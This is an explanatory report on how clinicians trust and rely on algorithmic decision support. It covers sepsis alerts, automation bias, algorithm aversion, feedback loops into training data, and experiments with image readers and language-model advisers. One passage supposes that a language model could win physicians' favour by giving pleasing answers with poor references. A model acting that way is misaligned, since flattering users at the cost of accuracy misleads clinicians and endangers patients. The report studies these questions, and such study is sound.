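# Clinicians' Trust in Algorithmic Decision Support and Its Effect on the Data Models See

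## What are trust and reliance, and what data does a deployed model see?

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses information or advice about a patient while they are caring for that patient. Some of it applies fixed rules, such as a warning when a drug conflicts with a known allergy. Much of the newer software uses a prediction model, a formula or neural network that developers fit to past patients' records and then apply to new patients. The clinician normally makes the final decision, so a prediction affects a patient only if somebody acts on it. That decision also affects which tests and treatment the patient gets and what goes into the record. Hospitals and developers later use the same records to judge the model and train its next version.

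### A sepsis alert and the record it leaves

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. It can kill quickly and is hard to spot early, so it is a common target for prediction tools. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes one such tool at Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana. A model from Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, sorts ward patients into four levels of risk, and an alert opens on the clinician's screen for patients in the top two.

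A nurse who gets the alert sees the patient's abnormal vital signs and laboratory values highlighted, and must answer in turn whether the symptoms suggest an infection, whether at least two of the listed signs are present, and whether there is organ dysfunction that a chronic condition does not explain. If all three answers are yes, a protocol opens under which the nurse can order a blood lactate test, check vital signs more often and start a timer that the whole team can see. A single no silences further alerts for 24 hours. Doctors get a shorter version, which they can dismiss by recording that they do not believe the patient has sepsis or that treatment is already adequate. Either response also silences alerts for 24 hours.

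Suppose the nurse has had several of these alerts this week and none of the patients turned out to have sepsis. Tonight's patient has a slightly raised temperature and a fast pulse, and the nurse answers no to the first question. The chart will then show a negative screening, no lactate result from this evening and a day without alerts. If the nurse had answered yes to every question, the same patient's chart would show a lactate value, more frequent vital signs and perhaps the start of a sepsis work-up.

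Weariness with earlier alerts is a common complaint. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital with a simpler, rule-based sepsis alert, and 50 of the 80 who knew the alert said that it fired so often as to cause fatigue. (Only 92 of the 673 trainees they invited replied, so the annoyed may be over-represented.)

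An override is a recorded decision not to follow an alert or recommendation, and it is easy to misinterpret. Over six months at Ochsner, staff answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients but started the protocol for only 39. For 182 of the others, the recorded reason was that the patient was already receiving appropriate care. Those staff agreed with the model's warning but had no further action to take.

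### Trust is a belief and reliance is a behaviour

Trust is a clinician's belief that a tool's output is good enough to act on, and researchers measure it by asking clinicians, usually with a questionnaire. Reliance is how far the clinician's decision follows the output, and researchers measure it from behaviour. The record shows what a clinician did, but not what they thought of the model. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction between trust and reliance in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for a model at all, because on the account in *Before and beyond trust*, trust also requires goodwill from the trusted party, which a sepsis model doesn't have. The narrower definition is enough for a hospital deciding whether to switch on an alert.

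The distinction between trust and reliance predates the current tools. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose examples include autopilots and paper mills, Lee and See describe a progression from beliefs about a machine to an attitude, an intention and then an act. They define trust as the attitude, one step later than the plain belief above, and reliance as the act. Workload, confidence in one's own skill, shortage of time and the effort of using the machine also affect this progression.

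A doctor can trust an alert and still close it because another patient is deteriorating faster. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) lists interrupted urgent work among the reasons that ten doctors and nurses in Chicago gave for dismissing alerts. People also sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not much trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out. For example, a ward rule that every flagged patient gets a lactate test would make staff act on alerts even when they doubted them.

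The simplest measure of reliance is how often the clinician agrees with the tool, but that includes cases in which the clinician would have done the same without it. Experimenters therefore often record a first answer, show the advice and record a second answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of this sort. Switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the tool's, and weight of advice is how far they move towards the tool's answer on a scale. A doctor who first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 40 points available, a weight of 0.25. This calculation is rarely possible on wards because it needs a recorded first answer, and with the Ochsner alert, for example, nobody writes one down before the alert opens.

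### When following the tool is appropriate

High reliance on a poor tool is dangerous and low reliance on a good one is wasteful, so the amount of reliance does not settle much. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For a sepsis alert that has just fired, the four combinations look like this:

| | Clinician follows | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
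| **Tool right** (patient has sepsis) | Appropriate reliance: treatment starts | Under-reliance: treatment waits |
| **Tool wrong** (patient does not) | Over-reliance: needless antibiotics | Appropriate rejection: the doctor looks for another cause |

A tool can also be wrong by staying silent, in which case the clinician follows it by doing nothing. Automation bias occurs when clinicians accept a tool's wrong output, or miss what the tool misses, because they are relying on the tool. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, call the first a commission error and the second an omission error. If a doctor gives needless antibiotics after a false alert but would have given them without it, the mistake is not automation bias. To detect the bias, researchers therefore have to know how clinicians decide without the tool.

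Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is at least as accurate as the alternative. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen published definitions, some of which describe reluctance after seeing the algorithm err and some a general resistance to algorithmic judgement. Filiz and colleagues use the term only where people know that the algorithm is better. That condition is hard to meet on a ward, where a nurse may not know how accurate an alert is for her patients. Even if she does know, a single dismissed alert is poor evidence of aversion, because she may have seen a good reason to dismiss it in the patient's chart.

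### What the clinician sees

The Ochsner tool is one of many that pair a risk score with an alert. Once the model's score crosses a threshold, the clinician sees it as a colour (orange for high risk, red for very high) and a sentence. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared another sepsis warning system in May 2026. That system, from Johns Hopkins University, monitors the record for signs of sepsis before a clinician suspects it.

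An image reader assigns a class to a scan or photograph. For example, a dermatologist sees a skin lesion on the screen with the software's answer, benign or malignant, beside it. She can form her own opinion from the same image, which is much harder to do with a score that combines many entries from a chart.

Treatment recommenders go beyond diagnosis and suggest what to do. Alongside its alert, the Pennsylvania hospital had a rule-based "sepsis advisor" that showed recent blood tests, allergies and current antibiotics next to suitable drug regimens, which clinicians could order from there. A prediction model can also recommend treatments. Such advice is hard to evaluate because a doctor who chooses a different drug never learns how the patient would have done on the one the tool proposed.

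A language-model adviser produces prose. The clinician may ask it for a diagnosis or a plan, or may review a message to a patient that it has drafted. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, gives the drafted message as an example of clinicians reviewing machine output. A clinician can follow only part of the advice, such as by accepting the diagnosis but changing the dose, or can accept a plan with one bad step that is easy to overlook. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, gives the example of a doctor who follows a model's advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection.

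### One thousand patients

A prediction model computes its output from inputs, which are facts about a patient. For the Epic sepsis model, these include vital signs and laboratory results. To train or evaluate a model, developers also need labels, which are the recorded diagnoses or outcomes that the model should predict. Because a sepsis label is based on evidence of the diagnosis in the patient's record, it may not always match whether the patient had sepsis.

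Take an invented ward with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the label.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| **No alert** | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of patients who have sepsis, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The model flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without sepsis that the model flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, 40 of 135, or about 30%.

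FPR and PPV are easy to confuse, but the nurse experiences the PPV. Seven in ten of her alerts are false, even though the model wrongly flags only one in ten patients without sepsis, because those patients far outnumber the patients who have it. PPV also depends on the base rate. On a ward where 100 in 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and FPR would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, a PPV of 47%.

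Two further measures assess the predicted risks that the alerts are based on. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect ranking. For the Epic model, Owoyemi and colleagues cite values of 0.76 to 0.88 at hospitals in Colorado and 0.63 in a validation elsewhere. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should turn out to have sepsis. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated model's predicted risks would not change the ranking or the AUC, but the model would then underestimate risk, and fewer patients would cross a fixed alert threshold.

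A predicted risk of 30% is not wrong just because one patient stays well, and only the outcomes of many such patients can show whether it was too high. Whether a doctor relies too much on alerts also depends on what following an alert means. On the invented ward, a doctor who follows every alert over-relies seven times in ten if following means giving antibiotics, but following them all may be sensible if it means drawing blood for a lactate test.

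### From prediction to record and back

In use, the steps come round in this order:

1. The model turns the patient's current record into a prediction.
2. A clinician follows the prediction, follows part of it or rejects it.
3. Tests and treatment go ahead, or they do not.
4. Test results enter the record as new inputs, and in time an outcome enters it too and serves as the label.
5. The hospital or the developer compares predictions with labels, and may retrain the model on the accumulated records.
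6. The old model or its successor makes the next prediction.

The result of a laboratory test that a nurse orders at 8 p.m. can change the same patient's score by 10 p.m., but it may be years before the model is retrained. Labels also depend on clinicians. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a hospital system in which the alert goes to a nurse, who informs a physician. The physician then reviews the chart and marks "Sepsis Ruled Out" yes or no on a form. A child who never sets off the alert does not go through this process, so any label for that child has to come from elsewhere in the record.

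Three terms from statistics and machine learning describe ways that predictions can change data. A confounding medical intervention is treatment that a prediction prompts and that changes the predicted outcome. For example, a sepsis prediction may prompt early antibiotics that stop an infection from turning into sepsis. Performative prediction is prediction, in any field, that changes the distribution of the data it is about. A feedback loop forms when a model's output alters data and those data are later used to train or evaluate a model.

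### Shift from use and shift from elsewhere

Distribution shift is a change in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them after developers have built a model. Much of it has causes unrelated to the model. An epidemic can fill the wards with feverish patients whose illness differs from those in the training data. A new laboratory analyser may give slightly higher readings than the old one, or a new record system may store the pulse under a different heading, so that the model receives a blank.

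Shift from use occurs when the tool changes what clinicians do. Lactate tests become more common because the alert prompts nurses to order them, or fewer patients deteriorate because treatment starts sooner. In principle, we can distinguish this from shift with outside causes by imagining the same hospital over the same months with the tool switched off. The epidemic would still arrive, but the extra lactate tests would not be ordered. The distinction matters when deciding whether to retrain the model. Retraining on recent records is a natural response to a change of analyser, because those records are the best guide to the model's next patients. After a shift from use, recent records describe patients whose care the model has already influenced, and retraining can carry that influence into the updated model.

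Hospitals seldom experience one kind of shift at a time. Ochsner introduced its alert in stages between June 2021 and November 2022, while Covid-19 was still arriving in waves. Completed sepsis screenings rose from 7 a week at the end of February 2022 to 139 a week at the end of August, and Fixler and colleagues attributed part of the rise to more hospitals joining. If lactate tests also rose over those months, the cause could be the alert, the virus or the new hospitals, and we couldn't tell which from the count alone.

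## How does a tool's track record change clinicians' reliance?

In experiments, clinicians' reliance only sometimes rises for good tools and falls for bad ones, as it would if they kept a fair count of each tool's right and wrong answers. A nurse who has seen several false sepsis alerts in a week has some reason to doubt the next one, but clinicians often can't tell whether a tool was right. Physicians have also kept following a wrong tool even when the outcomes that contradicted it were on the screen.

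### Aversion and appreciation outside medicine

The best-known experiments on this question used everyday forecasting and estimation tasks. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants first saw the forecasts and results of a statistical model, a human forecaster, both, or neither. They then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it outperform the human.

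The title of *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) suggests the opposite result. Participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

Both results can hold because the participants were at different stages. Logg and colleagues measured reliance before participants had seen the algorithm succeed or fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues observed a loss of confidence after participants had seen errors.

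In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional national security forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Doctors are more like those forecasters than the lay participants, because they are experts and their alternative to the tool is usually their own judgement.

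### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists use a tool that is accurate at first. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave every image a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious it is. A suggested category appeared beside each image, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

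When the tool's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced about 25% and the very experienced about 45%.

The tool's ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists real but misleading evidence of its accuracy. From the eleventh mammogram on, it was right 70% of the time, and a tool that accurate has less than a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. After seeing that run, someone who began with no opinion about the tool's accuracy could reasonably expect a 92% chance that the eleventh suggestion would be right. The later errors were mixed in with more than twice as many correct suggestions. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion also doesn't notice the error and sees only another case in which she and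 the tool agreed, so automation bias can keep the tool's mistakes from lowering her trust in it.

It is unclear how much the opening run contributed, because all 27 radiologists had it and there was no comparison group that met errors from the start. Sánchez (2026) includes an automation-bias experiment in mammography among the main studies in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, and classes simulated reading experiments in general as a "signal" that needs confirmation.

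A simulated tool with this many errors also can't show how radiologists behave when errors are rare. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists found five or six cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a tool that missed one cancer in five would miss one in roughly every 800 women, and a radiologist could work for a long time without encountering a miss. She might come to rely on the tool more than Dratsch's radiologists did, or she might be so used to reading without errors from the tool that the first one stands out. The experiment also can't show whether the tool would do harm overall, because that depends on its error rate, which the researchers chose.

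### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether clinicians would correct themselves if they could see how each patient fared. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians imagined treating a rare, fictitious disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

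In both experiments, the classification was unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients of either type recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients of either type recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both types was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

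| | Experiment 1: "high" | Experiment 1: "low" | Experiment 2: "high" | Experiment 2: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Recovery if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected recovery in the whole group | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

(The expected recovery in the whole group is a calculation from the rows above it.)

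The physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the "high" label and thought it worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they rated a useless drug as moderately effective even for patients with the "low" label.

After 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment also rated how reliable they thought the AI's classification had been. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint. Those who rated it as more reliable did not show a significantly larger difference between the two groups in how often they gave the drug, so trust as measured by the questionnaire was a poor predictor of reliance.

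Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group that received the same labels from a colleague or a textbook, so we cannot say how much of the effect was due to AI. They also reported treatment averaged over the whole session, which would make it hard to spot a physician who began to doubt the labels around the fortieth patient. Deferring to the labels was reasonable at first, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and, as the researchers point out, probably assumed that somebody had validated the system. The physicians' effectiveness ratings are harder to excuse, since they gave them after seeing all the outcomes.

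### How a poor record stays hidden

The table shows one reason the physicians in the first experiment could have believed the labels. They treated more of the "high" patients, and the drug worked, so more of the "high" patients recovered. A physician who looked only at who recovered would have seen about 19 recoveries among the 30 "high" patients and about 14 among the 30 "low" ones. The labels would have seemed right, even though the physician's own prescribing had produced the difference.

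She would have had to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients to discover the mistake, and even that comparison is noisy. Given the average group sizes of about 27 and 17 treated patients, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more between the two recovery rates for roughly a third of physicians, and some of them would have seen evidence that favoured the labels.

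In the second experiment, prescribing the drug could not change the recovery rate, but prescribing it more often meant that physicians saw more treated patients recover. On average, about 16 treated patients recovered in the "high" group and 8 in the "low" group. Physicians could discover that the drug was useless only from the untreated patients, and the "high" group had six or seven of them. Physicians who gave more doses to a group also tended to rate the drug as more effective for that group, as we would expect if they were counting successes and paying less attention to untreated patients.

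Chance alone can hide a large difference between tools. Suppose sepsis alerts are right 30% of the time on one ward, as in the invented example above, and 15% of the time on another. A nurse who handles ten alerts on the worse ward has an 18% chance of seeing three or more correct ones, while on the better ward the chance of seeing one or none in ten is 15%. Either nurse could easily misjudge the tool, and neither would learn much about patients who triggered no alert.

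Clinicians in practice have advantages over the physicians in these experiments. They know the disease, can read the patient's history, and can ask a colleague. But the experiments showed physicians the outcome one click after the decision. In practice, outcomes take longer to appear, and other treatments also affect them.

### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

A clinician can learn how accurate a tool is from a figure stated by a developer or hospital, or from seeing the tool succeed and fail. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, using lay people who made predictions with a model's help. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people later observed affected their trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what they had observed.

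Stated and experienced accuracy can also differ for good reasons. A stated figure usually comes from a validation study, and the model may do worse on patients elsewhere, as the Epic sepsis model did. Experienced accuracy comes from the clinician's own patients, but there may be few of them, and she may misjudge how well the tool performs, as the recovery experiments show.

Clinicians may give little weight to a stated accuracy figure. In a 2026 vignette study of 275 Spanish health professionals, stated accuracy mattered far less than familiarity, team consensus and explainability. The professionals might still reject a tool they had seen fail, because a missed cancer in one's own clinic is less abstract than a percentage in a written scenario. Listening to colleagues is also reasonable, since together they have seen many more patients than any one clinician, although a team can share a mistaken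 impression.

*Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, proposes that clinicians work through a library of test cases selected to show a tool's strengths and weaknesses before it goes live. They would gain useful experience quickly because the right answers would already be known, with no long wait for outcomes. But the choice of cases would matter a great deal. Ten easy cases in a row would repeat the opening of the mammography experiment, and a set made up mostly of failures could put clinicians off a good tool.

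### Correct advice that clinicians reject

In the mammography and recovery experiments, clinicians followed a tool's advice too often. Two studies of image reading also measured how often clinicians rejected a tool's advice when it was correct.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer, or the changes that precede it, in videos of Barrett's oesophagus. In this condition, the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. The endoscopists judged videos without help and then with an AI system that marked suspicious areas with a heatmap.

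In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, having fluid behind it or acutely infected. They then saw the same images in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI that was right on 18 of the 21.

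Both studies recorded clinicians' answers without the tool, so we can limit the comparison to cases where exactly one of the two, the tool or the clinician's first answer, was right. The percentages below are based on the counts reported in the two papers.

| | First answer wrong, tool right: final answer right | First answer right, tool wrong: final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eardrums, all 259 participants | 51% (784 of 1,530) | 54% (174 of 322) |
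| Barrett's, 18 non-experts | 38% (70 of 183) | 29% (15 of 52) |
| Barrett's, 4 experts | 28% (16 of 57) | 28% (5 of 18) |

Clinicians missed about half of the chances to correct a mistake with the eardrums, and nearly two-thirds with Barrett's oesophagus. More worryingly, they followed bad advice almost as readily as good advice. In the eardrum study, bad advice was slightly more likely to change a right first answer to a wrong one than good advice was to change a wrong first answer to a right one.

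Some changes in these studies were not responses to the tool. When a participant's first eardrum diagnosis was right and the tool agreed with it, the second diagnosis was still wrong 9% of the time. People don't always give the same answer to the same picture. In the eardrum study, the round with AI always came second, so practice could also account for some of the improvement.

The eardrum tool still raised accuracy overall, from 64% to 75%. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 images where the tool was right and fell from 41% to 25% on the three where it was wrong, a change of 16 percentage points in each case. The gains outweighed the losses only because the researchers had made the tool right six times as often as it was wrong. If it had been wrong on 30% of images, like the mammography tool after its opening run, and everyone had reacted the same way, the overall gain would have been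 about 6 points instead of 11.

Roser and colleagues attribute the rejection of correct advice to algorithm aversion. In their data, 16% of decisions were wrong even though the AI was right. (Their abstract also states that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but the 9% is a share of all changed decisions, 11 of 122.) But Filiz and colleagues' definition of aversion requires people to know that the algorithm is better, and these endoscopists had little experience of AI in their work. Survey respondents rated the AI's predictions as fairly trustworthy, and in interviews they often could not say why they had ignored it, except that it "did not feel right".

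The endoscopists may have been responding to the heatmap itself, which sometimes stayed in place for more than three seconds and sometimes flickered. The heatmap was steady in 82% of the successful corrections but only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. Flickering tends to mean that the model's prediction is uncertain, so a clinician who gave less weight to a flickering heatmap would be reacting sensibly to the case in front of her, whatever she thought of the tool's general record.

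Treatment advice can have even less influence. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians chose doses of fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients. Their choices matched the AI's recommendation about 42% of the time when they saw it, compared with 33% among clinicians who had not seen it, so most of the agreement was not evidence of reliance. In the spoken reasoning of seven participants, the researchers found no sign that the AI had meaningfully influenced any of their 21 decisions. These participants decided based on their first assessment of the patient, and a tool's track record can hardly affect clinicians who decide that way.

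The order in which clinicians saw the AI's answer and formed their own probably contributes to these differences. In the recovery experiments, physicians saw the AI's label before deciding, while the endoscopists and the eardrum readers had already committed to an answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university's account of its own research, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The design of the experiments may therefore matter as much as the clinicians in explaining why one experiment showed over-reliance and another under-reliance.

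### Experience helps, but how much depends on the measure

The mammography experiment gives the clearest evidence that experience helps. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?*, a newsletter's account of an experiment with diagnostic advice, reports a similar difference. After inaccurate advice, 27% of radiologists gave an incorrect diagnosis, compared with 41% of physicians with less experience of the task.

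The eardrum results are less tidy:

| | Tool right: without AI | Tool right: with AI | Tool wrong: without AI | Tool wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that the tool misled less experienced doctors more often. When the tool was wrong, though, accuracy fell most in the most experienced group, by 20 percentage points compared with 18 for the students. The most experienced doctors had started with higher accuracy, so they lost about a third of it while the students lost about half, which supports the researchers' conclusion. Even so, doctors with more than a decade of practice gave up many diagnoses they had got right on their own. The exact ranking of the groups isn't very reliable,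 because the wrong advice covered only three images and the most experienced group had only 34 members.

Experience can also make people less likely to take good advice. In the Barrett's study, experts corrected 28% of their mistakes when the AI was right, while non-experts corrected 38%. Roser and colleagues suggest that experts prefer to rely on their own expertise, and the experts were more confident throughout, but there were only four of them. In the eardrum study, the most experienced doctors gained 16 points from correct advice, slightly more than the students did, so experience doesn't always make people resist good advice.

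Surveys are consistent with the Barrett's result. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, 33 resident doctors rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers 6.5 on average, while 24 board-certified physicians rated theirs 5.4. Senior doctors may be better at spotting bad answers, or may just be less used to the software, but a survey can't separate these explanations.

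### Advice from language models

Language models give advice as fluent prose, which may make errors harder to notice. *Automation bias in large language model-assisted diagnostic reasoning among physicians trained in AI literacy* (2026), a randomised trial in the journal *NEJM AI*, tested whether training protects against this. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians took 20 hours of training on how the models work and how to catch their errors. They then worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers offered half of the physicians error-free suggestions and the other half suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases.

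According to Sánchez's summary, the erroneous advice still misled the trained physicians. AI-Rx goes too far in concluding that the answer is better system design and not better education. The 20 hours of training did not remove the problem, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the training reduced it.

An earlier trial found the opposite failure, in which physicians did not clearly benefit from an accurate model. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez presents this as evidence that a model's accuracy does not automatically transfer to its user. The physicians would have done much better by copying the model's answers, but we can't tell from the scores whether they rejected correct suggestions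 or never got them because they asked the wrong questions.

Knowing that advice comes from a machine seems to matter less than one might expect. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated advice equally highly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human specialist, and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates. Ben Shitrit, Idan and Volevich found that physicians gave similar scores to answers to real medical questions whether or not they knew the source.

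This fits neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them. A label alone doesn't seem to make physicians credulous or dismissive, which is encouraging. But Ben Shitrit and colleagues also found no correlation between the physicians' satisfaction and the accuracy or relevance of the literature that the answers cited. A language model could therefore gain a good reputation among its users by giving pleasing answers with poor references.

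### Do errors cost more trust than successes earn?

Health professionals often expect to lose trust in a tool easily. Those interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* described a sharp decline in trust after any deviation in the results. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a survey with interviews, mentions unsuccessful past experiences as a possible reason for scepticism. Together with the loss of confidence reported in *Algorithm aversion*, this suggests that trust falls faster than it rises.

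It would be partly rational for clinicians to lose more trust in a tool after an error than they gain after a correct answer. Suppose a doctor thinks a tool's accuracy is equally likely to be 95% or 70%, so she expects it to be right 82.5% of the time. If its next answer is right, she should raise that expectation to about 84%. If the answer is wrong, she should lower it to about 74%, and it would then take about six correct answers in a row to bring her back to 82.5%. Errors are more surprising than correct answers when a tool is good, so each error is more informative about its accuracy.

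When alerts are usually false, one more false alert should barely lower a clinician's trust. Suppose a nurse thinks an alert's PPV is equally likely to be 30% or 10%, so she expects 20% on average. Another false alert should lower her estimate only to about 19%, while a true one should raise it to 25%. Her trust may still decline over time, because she meets many more false alerts than true ones and each false alert takes up her time. But a steep drop after a single false alert would be an overreaction, though it might be reasonable after a single error by an image reader she thought nearly perfect.

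None of the clinical experiments above tested the asymmetry directly. That would require telling clinicians whether each piece of advice was right and measuring how much their reliance changed after a success and after a failure. Most research on trust uses self-reports instead. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them through self-reports. The physicians misled by the worthless classification rated its reliability 3.65 out of 5, so clinicians' reports of sharp declines in trust are weak evidence of what they do.

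Clinicians' reliance is most likely to follow a tool's track record when they learn the right answer soon and their own actions don't affect it. An endoscopist who takes a biopsy gets a pathology result that doesn't depend on the AI's output, though she gets no result for tissue she left alone because the AI didn't flag it. Sepsis alerts are harder to judge, because a patient who stays well after receiving antibiotics may have had an infection that the treatment stopped or no infection at all. Treatment recommendations are the hardest to judge, because the clinician never sees the result of the treatment she turned down. A treatment recommender's established reputation among staff, good or bad, may therefore have little to do with its accuracy.

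## Do explanations and confidence scores improve reliance?

Because clinicians often can't learn from experience how accurate a tool is, many developers add information to help them judge each piece of advice. An explanation is information about why the model gave its output, and a confidence score is an estimate of how likely that output is to be right. If either one improves reliance, clinicians should follow right advice more often, and wrong advice less often, than they would with the advice alone. Experiments with clinicians have found little sign that explanations do this. The result for confidence scores is better, but it comes from lay people guessing strangers' incomes.

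### More agreement is not better reliance

Suppose a tool advises on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Doctors who see only the advice follow it 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Adding either of two explanations, A or B, raises the overall rate to 75%.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
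| **Advice alone** | 48 | 12 | 60% | 56% |
| **With explanation A** | 60 | 15 | 75% | 65% |
| **With explanation B** | 68 | 7 | 75% | 81% |

(The last column assumes that doctors who reject wrong advice decide correctly and that doctors who reject right advice don't.)

Only explanation B helps doctors tell good advice from bad, which is what an explanation should do. With explanation A, doctors follow all advice more often, whether it is good or bad. Their accuracy still rises because the tool is usually right, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that an explanation has helped doctors judge the advice. If the tool were right only half the time, the doctors would make 50 correct decisions in 100 with or without explanation A.

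A proper test therefore needs both right and wrong advice, with separate results for each. It also needs a group that sees the same advice without the explanation. If researchers compare explained advice with no advice, they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

### Kinds of explanation and confidence display

A feature list shows the inputs that contributed most to a prediction, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure for a sepsis alert. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Other tools display similar past cases with their diagnoses, and a language model can write reasons in prose.

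Developers often produce feature lists and heat maps by applying a second method after the model has given its output. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) warn in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that such methods are hard to validate and that some fail basic sanity checks. A heat map can therefore misrepresent what the model did, even when the diagnosis is correct.

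Confidence scores differ from patient to patient, unlike a statement of overall accuracy such as "right 80% of the time". The overall figure can help a clinician decide how much to rely on the tool in general, but not in which cases to doubt it.

Tomsett and colleagues argue that users need both explanations and a measure of uncertainty. In their military example, an analyst sees that a model has classified an enemy vehicle by its camouflage. She knows that camouflage has nothing to do with the type of vehicle, so she doubts the answer. If the enemy then introduces a new camouflage pattern, the explanation may be meaningless, but a model that can detect unfamiliar inputs would report high uncertainty.

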